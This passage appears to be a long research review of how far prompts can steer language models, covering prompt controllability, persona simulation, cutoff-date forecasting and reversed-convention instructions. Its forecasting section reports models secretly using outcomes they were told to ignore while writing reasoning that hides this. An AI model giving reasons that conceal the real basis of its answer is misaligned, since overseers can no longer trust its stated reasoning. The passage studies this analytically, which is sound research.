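Control theory, a branch of engineering, studies how an input can bring a system, such as an aircraft on autopilot, to a desired state. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, apply it to language models. The system is a model with a fixed text to continue, the input is a prompt placed before that text, and the output is what the model writes next. The model always picks the most probable token, so the output doesn't depend on chance. The reachable set contains every output that at least one prompt can produce.

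Nobody can try every prompt, so Bhargava and colleagues define a statistical measure, k–ε controllability. Given a collection of fixed texts, each paired with a target output, a model is k–ε controllable if some prompt of at most k tokens produces the target for at least a fraction 1 − ε of the pairs. They tested only one-token targets, using short Wikipedia passages as the fixed texts and an algorithm to search for prompts of up to ten tokens.

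For Falcon-7b, an open model from 2023, the search reached the token that actually came next in the passage in 97.16% of cases, which corresponds to k = 10 and ε = 0.0284. The rate was 89.39% when the targets were the 75 tokens to which the model gave the highest probability. It fell to 46.43% when the experimenters drew targets uniformly from the whole vocabulary, so that most were very unlikely continuations. These rates are lower limits on what is reachable, because the search can fail even when a working prompt exists.

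Bhargava and colleagues also derived a limit on what a prompt can do through self-attention, the operation through which the tokens in a context influence one another's internal representations. The output of a self-attention layer combines a contribution from the prompt with a contribution from the fixed text. The prompt's contribution has a maximum size, which grows with the number of tokens in the prompt. If the fixed text pushes the output further from the target than k prompt tokens can correct, no prompt of that length will reach the target. The proof covers only one layer, though, and a language model stacks many layers with other operations between them.

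One finding fits poorly with the mixture argument. Among the targets drawn from the whole vocabulary that the search reached, unlikely tokens did not need longer prompts than likely ones. Prompts of four tokens or fewer made some of the least likely tokens the most likely. If a prompt worked only by accumulating evidence, with each token adding about the same amount, less likely outputs should have needed longer prompts. The search seems to have found strings with far stronger effects than ordinary text would have.

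That is also why we can learn little about ordinary instructions from these results. For prompts of four or more tokens, the search chose which tokens to swap using the model's gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would affect the output. Bhargava and colleagues deliberately allowed meaningless prompts. The search also tailored each prompt to one passage and one target token, whereas a persona prompt has to work on questions its author hasn't seen. Controlling one token, such as making a model begin its answer with "Yes", is also much easier than making it play a character for a whole reply.

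### Reachable and controllable sets in conversation

*GenCtrl*, by Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), brings the theory closer to ordinary use by treating a conversation as the system to control and a measurable property of the model's reply, such as its formality, as the output. The reachable set contains the values that the user can obtain from one starting prompt within a given number of turns. A set of values is controllable if the user can reach all of them from every starting prompt. In practice, the method only requires values to be reachable from a large share of starting prompts, such as 90%.

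The method needs no access to the model's internals. It samples conversations and records where they end up. To make this manageable, it divides a continuous scale into B bins and ignores any bin that conversations reach with a probability below p. The number of conversations to sample from one starting prompt is at least

max(B, ln(δ/B) / ln(1 − p))

where δ is the accepted risk of missing a bin that should count. Take a formality scale from 0 to 1 with ten bins, and set both p and δ to 0.05. A bin that conversations reach at least 5% of the time will be absent from n samples with a probability of at most 0.95ⁿ. With ten bins, the risk of missing one or more is at most 10 × 0.95ⁿ, and this falls below 0.05 at n = 104. The result does not depend on the model's size or design.

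A second bound gives the number of starting prompts:

ln(ε · δ′) / ln(1 − α)

Here α is the share of starting prompts from which a value may be unreachable, ε limits the error from values that the method wrongly counts as controllable, and δ′ is the accepted risk of exceeding that limit. With α set to 0.1 and the other two to 0.05, the method uses 57 starting prompts. It estimates a reachable set for each and keeps only the values that appear in all 57 sets.

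The two bounds interact, because a mistake in any one of the reachable sets can invalidate the final result. With 95% confidence in each set, the guaranteed confidence in all 57 together would be only about 5%. Raising the confidence in each to 99.9% increases the sample from 104 conversations per set to 180. The whole test then takes 10,260 conversations and has a confidence of just under 90%.

### Asking for a given level of formality

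Cheng and colleagues used the method on three small open models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. They asked each model for a story with a randomly chosen formality score between 0 and 1, and a separate neural network scored the result. Automatic messages then gave the model feedback for up to five turns. Each conversation began with text unrelated to formality, so that the opening would not work against the request. The researchers also checked by hand that the requested scores were attainable.

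Without examples in the request, none of the models was fully controllable after five turns, and all three leaned towards formal text. With five examples, Qwen and Gemma became fully controllable by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3 did not. For Qwen and Gemma, one turn with examples covered more of the scale than five turns of feedback without them, but for SmolLM3 it covered less.

Full controllability means that some request produces each level of formality, though not necessarily the request that names it. A model that wrote formal stories when asked for informal ones, and vice versa, could therefore be fully controllable. For this reason, Cheng and colleagues also measured the gap between the requested and actual scores. With examples, Qwen3-4B had a median error of 0.09 at the fifth turn, within the tolerance of 0.1.

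They also compared Qwen models of different sizes without giving them examples. Larger models could reach more of the formality scale, but even the 14-billion-parameter model missed the requested score by about 0.25 on average, while stories with random scores would miss by 0.33. The paper gives the number of turns as five in one place and one in another, so it is unclear how much feedback the model had received.

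Formality may be an unusually awkward target, because people don't normally ask for a story with a formality of 0.3. The same Gemma model was almost perfectly accurate when asked for an even or odd number, or for a string of a given length. Cheng and colleagues conclude that each task needs its own test. Their guarantees hold only for the kinds of requests and starting prompts that the experimenters sampled, and for the scoring method used. An "unreachable" value is one that the sampled requests would rarely or never produce, though a differently worded request might.

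### From existence to plain language

The two kinds of result differ on that last possibility. Wolf's and Bhargava's proofs and searches concern whether any suitable prompt exists among an enormous number of candidates. Falcon's vocabulary of 65,536 tokens allows about 10⁴⁸ different ten-token prompts. Bhargava and colleagues searched among them using gradients, which someone typing into a chat window does not have. Wolf and colleagues' construction requires text from the target component, and they obtained a substitute by training a second model to behave as desired. A teacher who could train such a model could use it as the simulated pupil and would not need the prompt.

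Bayes' rule also suggests why a plain instruction can be weaker than a demonstration. A prompt favours the target component to the extent that it is more probable under that component than under the rest of the mixture. Pupils who struggle with maths write wrong sums, but they hardly ever write "Answer as a pupil who struggles with maths", which is something teachers and software developers write. On this account, the instruction by itself is poor evidence that a struggling pupil is about to speak. Post-training presumably makes up for much of this by rewarding models for following instructions, though the mixture argument can't be used to estimate how much.

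The formality experiment most closely resembled ordinary use. Each follow-up message stated in plain English whether the model's story had been too formal or too informal, and gave the requested and actual scores. Despite this feedback, the models often overshot the target. This was most visible in Qwen and Gemma when they had examples, even though they were the two models that could reach every level of formality on the scale.

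## How far can a prompt move a model away from its training data?

If prompts work by supplying evidence, a model should need a stronger prompt to produce a behaviour that was rare in its training data than one that was common. Testing this directly would require counting how often the behaviour occurs in the data, but most developers don't publish their data, so researchers rely on substitutes. They can use opinion surveys to identify which combinations of traits are rare among people, and real respondents' answers to estimate how much a simulated population should vary. They can also use a model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end, to separate events it may have read about from those it cannot have. The choice of substitute largely determines whether an experiment can show that the training data caused a failure, or only that the failure fits that explanation.

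### People with unusual opinions

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) measured how well models express opinions that are uncommon in a persona's group. They took the opinions from surveys by the American pollster Pew Research Center and compared three pairs of groups, consisting of liberals and conservatives, white and Black people, and men and women. For each pair, they chose the twenty relevant opinions on which the two groups differed most. A persona is congruous if its opinion is more common in its own group than in the other group of the pair, and incongruous if it is less common, as with a liberal who supports higher military spending.

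Each such combination is uncommon, but in Pew's data, 44.5% of Americans who identify as liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side. A simulated survey that left these people out would make the country look more divided than it is.

Seven models wrote 50 statements from each persona's point of view. GPT-4 classified each statement as more likely to support the assigned opinion or its opposite. The steerability score is the percentage of statements that supported the assigned opinion. Unlike Miehling and colleagues' index, it does not subtract a baseline. GPT-4's classifications agreed well with human raters', with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 on 1,200 statements. The table gives the average scores of the seven models.

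| Topic | Opinion with no group | Congruous persona | Incongruous persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

Incongruous personas scored 9.7 percentage points lower than congruous ones on average, and the gap was widest in politics, at 16.6 points. Relative to stating the opinion alone, adding a group that usually holds it changed the score by at most one point, while adding a group that usually doesn't lowered it by 5.7 to 15.7 points. All three conditions used the same sixty opinions, so the drop came from mentioning the group rather than from some opinions being harder to argue for. Models sometimes wrote the group's stereotypical view even though the prompt explicitly stated the opposite one.

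These results fit an explanation based on training data, but they do not establish why the models associate the groups with those views. Liu and colleagues hypothesise that models overgeneralise from what most members of a group believe. However, the Pew surveys measure how common an opinion is among Americans, not how often it appears in training text, and nobody compared the models before and after each phase of training. The models also all date from 2023. The most capable of them, GPT-3.5, already showed almost no gap on race and gender, although its score on politics fell from 100% to 83.5%.

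A model's own opinions, as measured by a multiple-choice survey, were a poor guide to which personas it could play. When models answered the original survey questions in multiple-choice form without a persona, they were more steerable towards the opinion they had favoured in only 51.5% of cases, barely above the 50% expected by chance. How strongly a model favoured an opinion explained less than 2% of the variation in steerability towards it, although many scores were already close to 100%, which left little variation to explain.

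### Agreement at the cost of variety

A model can get a high steerability score by writing nearly the same statement 50 times. Liu and colleagues therefore also measured semantic diversity, the average distance in meaning between the statements a model wrote for the same persona. They calculated the distance using a separate model that turned each statement into a list of numbers representing its meaning.

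The Llama-based models with preference training were more steerable than those with only supervised fine-tuning. They averaged 90.3% and 87.8% for the two kinds of preference training, against 81.1% without it. But their statements were less varied. The paper reports a fall in semantic diversity of up to 58.2%, and only GPT-3.5 scored low enough to produce that figure. Its diversity was 0.186, while the other six models ranged from 0.353 to 0.535, so the largest possible drop among them is 34%. The experimenters had no version of GPT-3.5 without preference training, so the 58.2% figure also reflects every other difference between GPT-3.5 and the open models.

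The Tulu 2 models allow a fairer comparison because they come in versions with and without preference training. With preference training, diversity was 11% lower in the 70-billion-parameter model and 17% lower in the 7-billion-parameter model. Preference training probably narrows the range of what a persona says, but by much less than 58%.

Incongruous personas also made slightly less varied statements than congruous ones (0.416 against 0.431), but they exaggerated the features of their group less (a caricature score of 0.114 against 0.146). Giving a persona an unexpected opinion may therefore make it less stereotypical, provided the model expresses that opinion.

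### When the prompt omits the unusual opinion

Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, define incongruity more broadly, calling an answer incongruous if it is a person's true answer but has a low probability given that person's background. Their example is a climate activist who supports strict emissions limits but, contrary to what most people would expect, opposes phasing out coal because they worry about the stability of the electricity grid.

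The main test data come from the American Trends Panel, the Pew survey that Liu and colleagues also used. They cover 2,200 respondents across seven topics, with twelve questions per topic. In the full dataset of 9,106 cases, 60.7% are incongruous, meaning that the respondent's view differs from the most common view in their group. The share can be this high because the most common answer to a question with several options can easily get less than half of the votes.

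With prompting alone, Llama 3.1 8B predicted 28.8% of the respondents' answers correctly, Qwen 2.5 7B 28.1%, and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model 27.4%. The questions shown in the paper have four options, including a refusal to answer, so random guessing would be correct about 25% of the time. Chu and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to strong priors from pretraining, which make the models revert to generic answers.

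Their own breakdown of the results casts doubt on this. Accuracy on congruous cases was only 28.6%, 29.3% and 28.5% for the three models, between 0.2 and 1.7 points higher than on incongruous cases. Models that simply followed group stereotypes should have done very well on congruous cases and badly on incongruous ones. All three models also scored exactly 13.8% on politics and 24.5% on journalism. Three models are unlikely to get identical scores by chance, so they may have picked the same option for every respondent.

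The failure may simply be due to how little the prompts reveal about the respondents. One prompt says only that the respondent is a conservative with an income between $50,000 and $60,000, then asks whether there are too many or too few women in top business positions. A person couldn't work out the respondent's answer from that description either. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, a model that contradicted an opinion stated in the prompt had failed to follow it. Here the prompt leaves the opinion out, so a wrong guess provides little evidence about how far a prompt can move a model away from its training data. The remedy in the paper's title combines respondents' earlier answers with further training, so its gains don't isolate the effect of a better prompt either.

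### Simulating a whole population

A model can play each persona acceptably and still misrepresent the population that the personas make up. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this failure persona collapse, in which personas that should behave differently give answers that are too alike. They wrote 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each, including age, country, political views and hobbies. Eight models answered a personality questionnaire as each persona, rating 44 statements from 1 to 5. The models also judged 131 moral scenarios and wrote short self-introductions. The researchers compared the questionnaire answers with those of 2,058 Americans.

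They think the collapse happens because models use a few conspicuous attributes and ignore the rest. If only two of the 26 attributes affected a model's answers, and each had three possible values, the 1,144 personas would reduce to nine types, however detailed their descriptions.

The self-introductions provide some evidence for this. Averaged over the eight models, 89% of the introductions mentioned the persona's gender and 86% the country, but only 30% mentioned age and 23% social class. The study has no introductions written by people for comparison, though, and many people would also leave out their social class.

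To measure collapse in the questionnaire, the researchers treated each person's 44 answers as a point in a space with 44 dimensions. Coverage is the share of human respondents who have at least one simulated persona nearby, where the distance to a respondent's closest human neighbours defines "nearby". A population can have good coverage and still consist mostly of tight clusters, which the Hopkins statistic detects. It compares two total distances: u, from randomly placed points to the nearest persona, and w, from randomly chosen personas to their nearest neighbour:

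H = u / (u + w)

For randomly scattered personas, the two distances are about equal and H is 0.5. If the personas form tight clusters, w is small and H approaches 1.

Complexity measures the number of independent ways in which neighbouring personas differ. If points lie along a line, doubling the radius around one of them roughly doubles the number of neighbours. On a flat surface the number quadruples, and in d dimensions it grows by a factor of 2ᵈ, so d can be estimated from how fast the number grows with the radius. The last column in the table below is the effective number of answer options in use, which is 1 if everyone gives the same answer to a question and 5 if all five answers are equally common.

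| Population | Coverage | Complexity (d) | Clustering (H) | Effective options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 14.4 | 0.57 | 3.69 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 7.3 | 0.71 | 2.98 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 5.1 | 0.70 | 3.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 5.3 | 0.69 | 3.36 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 4.6 | 0.91 | 1.36 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 22.3 | 0.50 | 4.49 |

Seven of the eight models produced populations that were more tightly clustered and less complex than the human one. CoSER-Llama-8B, which has extra training in role-play, was the most extreme, giving the middle rating 83.7% of the time and never using 2 or 4. Answers from MiniMax-M2-Her, another role-play model, varied more than people's did, but they mostly fell outside the range of human answers and only loosely followed the assigned personalities.

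When Xiao and colleagues increased the number of personas from 50 to 1,100, the models gained little coverage. The comparison with humans is imperfect because the invented personas came from many countries and the human respondents only from the United States. But when the researchers had Qwen3-32B answer as the 2,058 people in the human sample, the answers still fell into separate clusters.

### Following the persona too closely

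The persona descriptions also assigned a low, neutral or high level of each of five personality traits. The models that most reliably followed these levels exaggerated the differences between them. In every model with a rank correlation above 0.9 between assigned level and questionnaire score, the scores of personas assigned high and low levels of a trait differed by an average of at least 7.7 standard deviations. In Qwen3-32B, the difference was 13.7 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures the spread within each level, so the difference is large when the levels are far apart or when personas on the same level have nearly identical scores.

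Xiao and colleagues point out that psychologists call a difference of 2 "huge". But that standard comes from comparing groups such as men and women, who were not selected for personality. A fairer comparison would be between people who score high and low on a trait. If scores are normally distributed, the top and bottom thirds differ by about 4.1 standard deviations. The best-performing models still exceed that by a wide margin, so they do exaggerate the trait, though less than the paper's comparison suggests.

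Responsiveness and fidelity therefore conflict in whole populations as well as in single personas. A benchmark that checks only whether the personas are in the right order would reward the exaggeration.

Collapse also depended on the task. CoSER-Llama-8B had the narrowest range of answers about personality but the widest about moral scenarios. Qwen3-4B had the best coverage in the personality test, yet it gave the same answer for all 1,144 personas in 17 of the 131 moral scenarios. Across all models, a persona's political views explained at most 0.5% of the variation in moral judgements. That seems very low, but without human answers to these scenarios, we can't tell how much politics should have mattered.

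The study doesn't trace the collapse to the training data, because all its models had been through post-training and base models don't follow persona instructions reliably enough to serve as a comparison. Further training on role-play can worsen the collapse. Coverage fell from 0.47 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.16 for CoSER-Llama-8B, which was built from it. But Llama's answers were already too alike before the role-play training, and their similarity could come from pretraining, post-training or both.

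### Speaking for a community

Online communities are a different test, because their members leave a written record of what they think. *STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) covers 30 pairs of contrasting Reddit communities, such as parents and people who have decided not to have children. GPT-4o used posts and comments from 2024 to write 5,552 multiple-choice questions, along with the answer that best represented each community. The best of the 13 models tested reached an accuracy of around 65%.

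The paper puts human experts' accuracy at 81%, but this number is hard to interpret. In its detailed results, almost the same figure, 0.815, is the Cohen's kappa between the human annotators' combined answers and GPT-4o's. With two equally common options, that kappa would correspond to about 91% agreement. The annotators also chose between two options, while the paper's illustration of the models' task has at least three. The models probably did worse than people, but how much worse is uncertain.

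One version of the prompt only named the community, while another contained twelve questions and answers representing the community's views on the same topic as the test question. For nearly all models, these examples worked better than no context and better than examples about other topics. This fits the idea that demonstrations provide stronger evidence than plain instructions, although the examples also contain information about the community that a model may never have learned.

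Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best when the prompt only named the community. Chen and colleagues suggest that these models learned more about Reddit communities in pretraining, and that DeepSeek-V3 did not benefit from any of the prompts because most of its pretraining text was not in English. They did not examine the pretraining data of any of these models, so both explanations are conjectures. Differences in post-training could also explain these results. The paper acknowledges that the answer key could have favoured models that resemble GPT-4o.

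Models varied widely in how well they used the same examples. On abortion, Qwen-2.5-32B answered 81.2% of questions correctly with on-topic examples, while Llama-3.2-3B answered only 28.1% correctly. Accuracy was generally high for diet and religion and low for music and technology. Chen and colleagues think that communities with clear norms are easier to imitate than communities that share only a taste. This is plausible, but it would also be true for a human impersonator, so the difficulty need not come from a training prior that opposes the prompt.

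### Contradicting a fact and ignoring one

A prompt can contradict a fact that a model has learned, or it can tell the model to answer without using the fact. A false statement in the prompt, such as a much lower melting point for iron, has to outweigh a strong prior, but unlike an instruction to ignore the fact, it puts the desired answer into the context, where the model can copy it. According to the mixture argument, the false statement is also evidence that the text is fiction or a thought experiment, in which later sentences usually stay consistent with the premise. A correction may still follow, as with the pupil's wrong sums.

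An instruction to ignore a fact doesn't give the model anything to use in its place, so the model has to work out what it would have answered if it had never learned the fact. People find this difficult too. Once they know an outcome, they tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias.

Researchers have studied such instructions by telling models to disregard everything after a given date. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested this with factual, semantic and counterfactual questions, and reports that the method has both potential and limitations. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) describes the counterfactual questions as ones to which the later knowledge is only causally related. For example, someone might tell a model to use only what was known in 2019 and ask whether Tokyo will host the Olympics in 2020. The question does not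 mention the pandemic, but a model trained on text about it might still answer no.

Prompt wording can make a difference. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* introduces two prompts that have the model recall information before it answers. Across three benchmarks and three models, these prompts consistently worked better than asking for a direct answer or step-by-step reasoning, and they helped most with counterfactual questions. But a better score does not show that later knowledge has stopped influencing the model. Testing that requires comparing the model's answers with what it does when it actually lacks the knowledge.

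### Forecasting events that have already happened

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with forecasting questions. Developers can try to measure how well a model predicts the future, without waiting years for the outcomes, by asking about past events and instructing the model to forget what happened. If this works, the model should predict events from before its knowledge cutoff no better than events from after it.

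Nine models answered 477 yes/no questions from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus. The outcomes of 201 questions were known before the earliest cutoff of any of the models, and the outcomes of 276 became known only after the latest. Each model gave a probability p that the event would happen. The Brier score of a forecast is

(p − y)²

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% for an event that happens scores 0.01, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

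Without special instructions, the models did much better on the older questions. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023 closed 48% of the gap overall, but the figure was 91% for business questions and only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suspect that models learn the outcomes of heavily reported events, such as elections, more thoroughly, but they did not measure how much coverage each event had received. Their explanation would fit the log-odds account, in which an answer with a stronger prior takes more evidence to shift.

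The 52% may overstate how much the models used forbidden knowledge. A model that obeyed the instruction perfectly would have to predict at most about fifteen months ahead for the older questions, whose outcomes were known before April 2024, but more than two years ahead for the newer ones. Distant events are usually harder to predict, so even an obedient model might do worse on the newer questions.

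Other comparisons in the study avoid this problem. DeepSeek-V3.2's training data include all or most of the last quarter of 2024, while GPT-5.1's end in September 2024. On questions resolved in that quarter, DeepSeek had a Brier score of 0.136 and GPT-5.1 had 0.204. When neither model could have known the outcome, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 (0.23 against 0.21), so its lead on the late-2024 questions was not simply due to better forecasting.

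The timing of the decline is even stronger evidence. When the models were told to ignore later events, GPT-5.1's score worsened abruptly by about 0.13 for events after September 2024, and DeepSeek's by about 0.17 for events after January 2025. If the questions had become harder over time, the scores should have worsened gradually, or at the same date for both models. Human forecasters found the older and newer questions almost equally hard, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243 in the first two weeks after each question opened.

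This is much stronger evidence about the role of training data than the persona experiments provide. Each model received the same instruction for events before and after its training cutoff, but its forecasts got worse at the cutoff. The outcomes in the training data must therefore have influenced the forecasts despite the instruction. However, the study tested only a few wordings of the instruction, and a different prompt might suppress more of that influence.

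### Reasoning that looks ignorant

Asking the models to reason step by step made little difference once the prompt included the cutoff instruction. The three models trained specifically to reason had a larger remaining gap than the other six, at 0.086 against 0.064 with direct answers and 0.097 against 0.067 with written reasoning. Li and colleagues propose that reinforcement learning teaches models to construct acceptable reasons for an answer they already know. But some of the other six models were fairly small and may have memorised fewer outcomes, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of reasoning training from that of knowing more.

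Models rarely revealed in their written reasoning that they were using later knowledge. GPT-4o checked the reasoning for references to events after the simulated cutoff and found none in more than 98% of cases. Human reviewers agreed with its verdict in 94% of a sample of 36 cases. In one obvious leak, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% probability that a new country would join NATO in 2023, explaining that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had already ratified the application. Far more often, models cited only general considerations, such as how rarely wars end in a lasting ceasefire within a year, and only the accuracy of their forecasts showed that they knew the outcomes.

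## How far can a prompt move a model away from its post-training?

An instruction to ignore later events requires a model to set facts aside. Other instructions require it to drop habits that post-training rewards, such as answering correctly, laying text out neatly and being considerate. In experiments, the same model can drop one habit almost every time and keep another that looks no harder to drop, even though it needs no new knowledge to make a spelling mistake or leave out a bulleted list.

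### Requests that reverse a convention

The sample answers that annotators write for supervised fine-tuning are nearly always correct, tidy and free of typing errors. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reverses these conventions to produce eight types of request. Experts wrote the first questions, language models generated many more from them, and experts reviewed the results. The benchmark contains 506 questions, each in Chinese and English, for a total of 1,012.

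The table shows a typical request of each type and the English scores of two versions of Qwen3-235B, one of which was trained to reason in writing before it answers.

| Type | Typical request | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question correction | A sum with the answer 1,520, which is not among the four options | 34.8 | 5.9 |
| Intentional textual flaws | Three sentences with one, two and three typing errors | 35.7 | 56.6 |
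| Code without comments | A database command with no explanatory comments | 85.4 | 79.7 |
| Counter-conventional formatting | Ten pieces of fitness advice without a list or paragraphs | 21.7 | 57.9 |
| Deliberately incorrect answers | Ten easy questions, of which the model may get only five right | 21.9 | 58.4 |
| Instructional induction | Two people run the length of a 400-metre path at different speeds: how far did each run? | 46.8 | 40.3 |
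| Mid-turn instruction modification | A prompt that withdraws several questions, then asks how many sides a triangle has | 59.3 | 64.8 |
| Counterfactual answering | A passage that names H. G. Wells as the author of *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, and a question about who wrote it according to the passage | 51.9 | 68.5 |

Language models marked the answers. The first judge was 88% accurate when compared with scores that human experts had verified. Accuracy rose to 98% after the researchers chose the best judge and marking instructions for each type of request.

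Overall English scores ranged from 30.4 out of 100 for Qwen3-30B-Instruct to 75.7 for OpenAI's o3 at its high reasoning setting. GPT-5 scored 73.7. These models had all come out by September 2025, and newer ones may do better. Success with ordinary instructions poorly predicted these scores. Qwen3-235B without reasoning ranked fifth of 15 models on IFEval, an older benchmark of requirements that a program can check, but fifteenth on the inverted version.

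The scores for code and formatting may be mislabeled. The overall scores add up only if the code column covers 41 English questions and the formatting column 99, but the paper's description of the data lists 99 for code and 41 for formatting. Every model scored higher on one of the two types, but it is uncertain which.

The types also test different things. A question-correction prompt presents a faulty multiple-choice question with no unusual instruction, and the model gets credit for pointing out the fault. Claude 4 Opus worked out that an empty cup weighed 75 grams, noted that this was not an option, and then chose 45 grams as "a reasonable middle value". It spotted the fault but still tried to do what the format seemed to require. The low scores on this type, including the drop from 34.8 to 5.9 in the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B, may therefore reflect too much compliance rather than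 too little. The question about the two runners likewise tests careful reading.

Asking for deliberately incorrect answers is a much better test of whether a prompt can override a trained habit. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 93.9 on the English questions of this type and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0. ByteDance's Doubao-1.6, told that it was allowed only one correct answer to five easy questions, answered all five correctly, including the capital of Japan. Language also mattered, as the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 58.4 in English and 94.6 in Chinese. Its Chinese score shows that it can give wrong answers on request, so most of its failures in English must have another cause. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it does better in Chinese because its developers are Chinese.

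They blame supervised fine-tuning for the failures in general, but they did not test any model before and after that phase. All the models in the comparison had post-training, including the ones that did well. The benefit of reasoning is also hard to isolate in the Qwen models, because the two versions had different post-training. The researchers avoided this problem by testing an earlier release of Doubao-1.6, which can run with or without reasoning, and it too did best with reasoning on.

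### Reversed instructions and model size

A model can fail to give a deliberately wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one, or hit on a wrong answer by luck for the same reason. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, dealt with this by counting only questions that a model can answer when asked normally. They gave each question twice. In multiple-choice tests, the reversed instruction was to pick a wrong option. For judging whether a text was positive or negative, it was to give the opposite label, and for arithmetic, to give twice the answer. Their failure rate is

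failure rate = (questions with the original answer under both instructions) / (questions with the original answer under the normal instruction)

If a model normally gets 80 questions right and still gives the original answer to 60 of them when told not to, its failure rate is 75%. The experimenters tested five sizes of Qwen3.5, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on nine datasets, and averaged the results over three wordings of each instruction. The table shows the failure rates on one dataset for each task.

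| Parameters | Reading comprehension | Financial sentiment | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 95.7% | 97.7% | 60.7% |
| 2 billion | 98.0% | 94.1% | 21.5% |
| 4 billion | 80.7% | 32.5% | 19.9% |
| 9 billion | 25.1% | 57.3% | 5.2% |
| 27 billion | 4.2% | 2.4% | 17.7% |

When the smallest model knew the correct option in reading comprehension, it almost always chose it, whatever the instruction. A model that picked options at random would have failed to comply only 25% of the time. The largest model nearly always complied on this task, and it failed less than 2% of the time on two sets of science questions.

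Larger models did not always do better, however. The 2-billion model ignored the instruction more often than the 0.8-billion model on all three multiple-choice datasets. The 9-billion model's rate for financial sentiment varied so much between the three wordings (a standard deviation of 47 points) that the average does not represent any one of them well.

The arithmetic figures are also harder to interpret than the others. A model avoids a failure by giving any number other than the original answer, so a low failure rate does not show that it doubled the answer. The smallest model's 60.7% is based on very few questions, because it solved only 8.7% of the 180 problems under the normal instruction.

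Even on questions a model can answer, this design doesn't fully separate habit from ability. The experimenters turned off written reasoning and, for multiple-choice and sentiment questions, took the answer from the model's first token. The model therefore had to find the right answer and reverse it in a single step. A very small model might register the instruction but be unable to do both at once. Farajidizaji and Raina acknowledge that their measure doesn't explain why the models fail.

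### Playing someone less able

An instruction to play a weak pupil is vaguer than one to pick a wrong option or double a number, because the model has to decide which mistakes to make and where. Senthil Kumar and colleagues found in early trials that a single sentence about below-average performance did not change the output. Their final prompt for the weak pupil listed the pupil's difficulties as careless errors, lack of confidence, reliance on finger counting, and anxiety about maths. It told the model to add a comment wherever it showed one of them. Each model answered 100 problems three times.

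The researchers then tried two variations. One added a worked example in which a weak pupil reasons badly and gets the wrong answer. The other asked the model to reflect and revise, which had worked so well on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | No persona | Weak pupil | With an example | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0 | 46.3 | 62.0 | 46.0 |
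| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.6 | 79.3 | 68.6 | 49.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0 | 74.0 | 93.3 | 27.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 76.7 | 75.0 | 68.6 | 75.3 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.6 | 92.0 | 92.7 | 90.7 |
| GPT-4o | 97.6 | 79.3 | 88.0 | 74.0 |
| o1 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

The paper's introduction is more pessimistic than these results justify. It says accuracy fell by less than five percentage points for most models, but that is true of only three of the seven. Accuracy fell by 12 to 29 points for the other four.

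Showing the models one example of a pupil's wrong solution made Claude, GPT-4o and the smaller Llama more accurate, so a demonstration can weaken the persona it was meant to strengthen. Under the mixture argument, the example should have strengthened the persona, as it did for Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-3.5-turbo. One example is a weak test of that argument, however, since Bigelow and colleagues used up to 128.

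Adding detail to a prompt could also make a model follow it less closely. When the prompt gave the pupil's race, Claude's accuracy as a weak pupil rose from 74.0% to between 88.0% and 89.7%. After revision, its accuracy was 27.0% without the pupil's race and between 88.3% and 91.0% with it. The figures were similar for African American, white and Hispanic pupils, so the added description itself, rather than a stereotype about one group, seems to have weakened the instruction for Claude. Other models' results varied more between groups. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 6.0 points for white pupils and by less than 3 for the other two groups.

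Comments that models added to their own work indicate that o1 did make arithmetic slips in character, but noticed and corrected them before giving the final answer. Senthil Kumar and colleagues suggest that training had taught o1 to check its work and that it kept doing so despite the persona. This explanation fits o3-mini's score of 93.9 for deliberately incorrect answers. At least one of OpenAI's reasoning models is evidently willing to write something false, and a list of one-line answers gives a model fewer chances to correct itself than a worked solution does. The models and tasks differ, though, so the comparison makes the explanation more plausible but does not confirm it.

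A fall in accuracy also doesn't prove that a model is playing its persona well. Llama 3.1 8B already gets a quarter of the problems wrong without a persona, and hesitant, muddled reasoning could cause mistakes whatever persona it was given. The researchers say they were testing whether models follow the instruction, not whether the errors resemble those of real pupils. Dong and colleagues tackle the same problem with contrastive decoding rather than a better-worded prompt.

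### Playing an ordinary person

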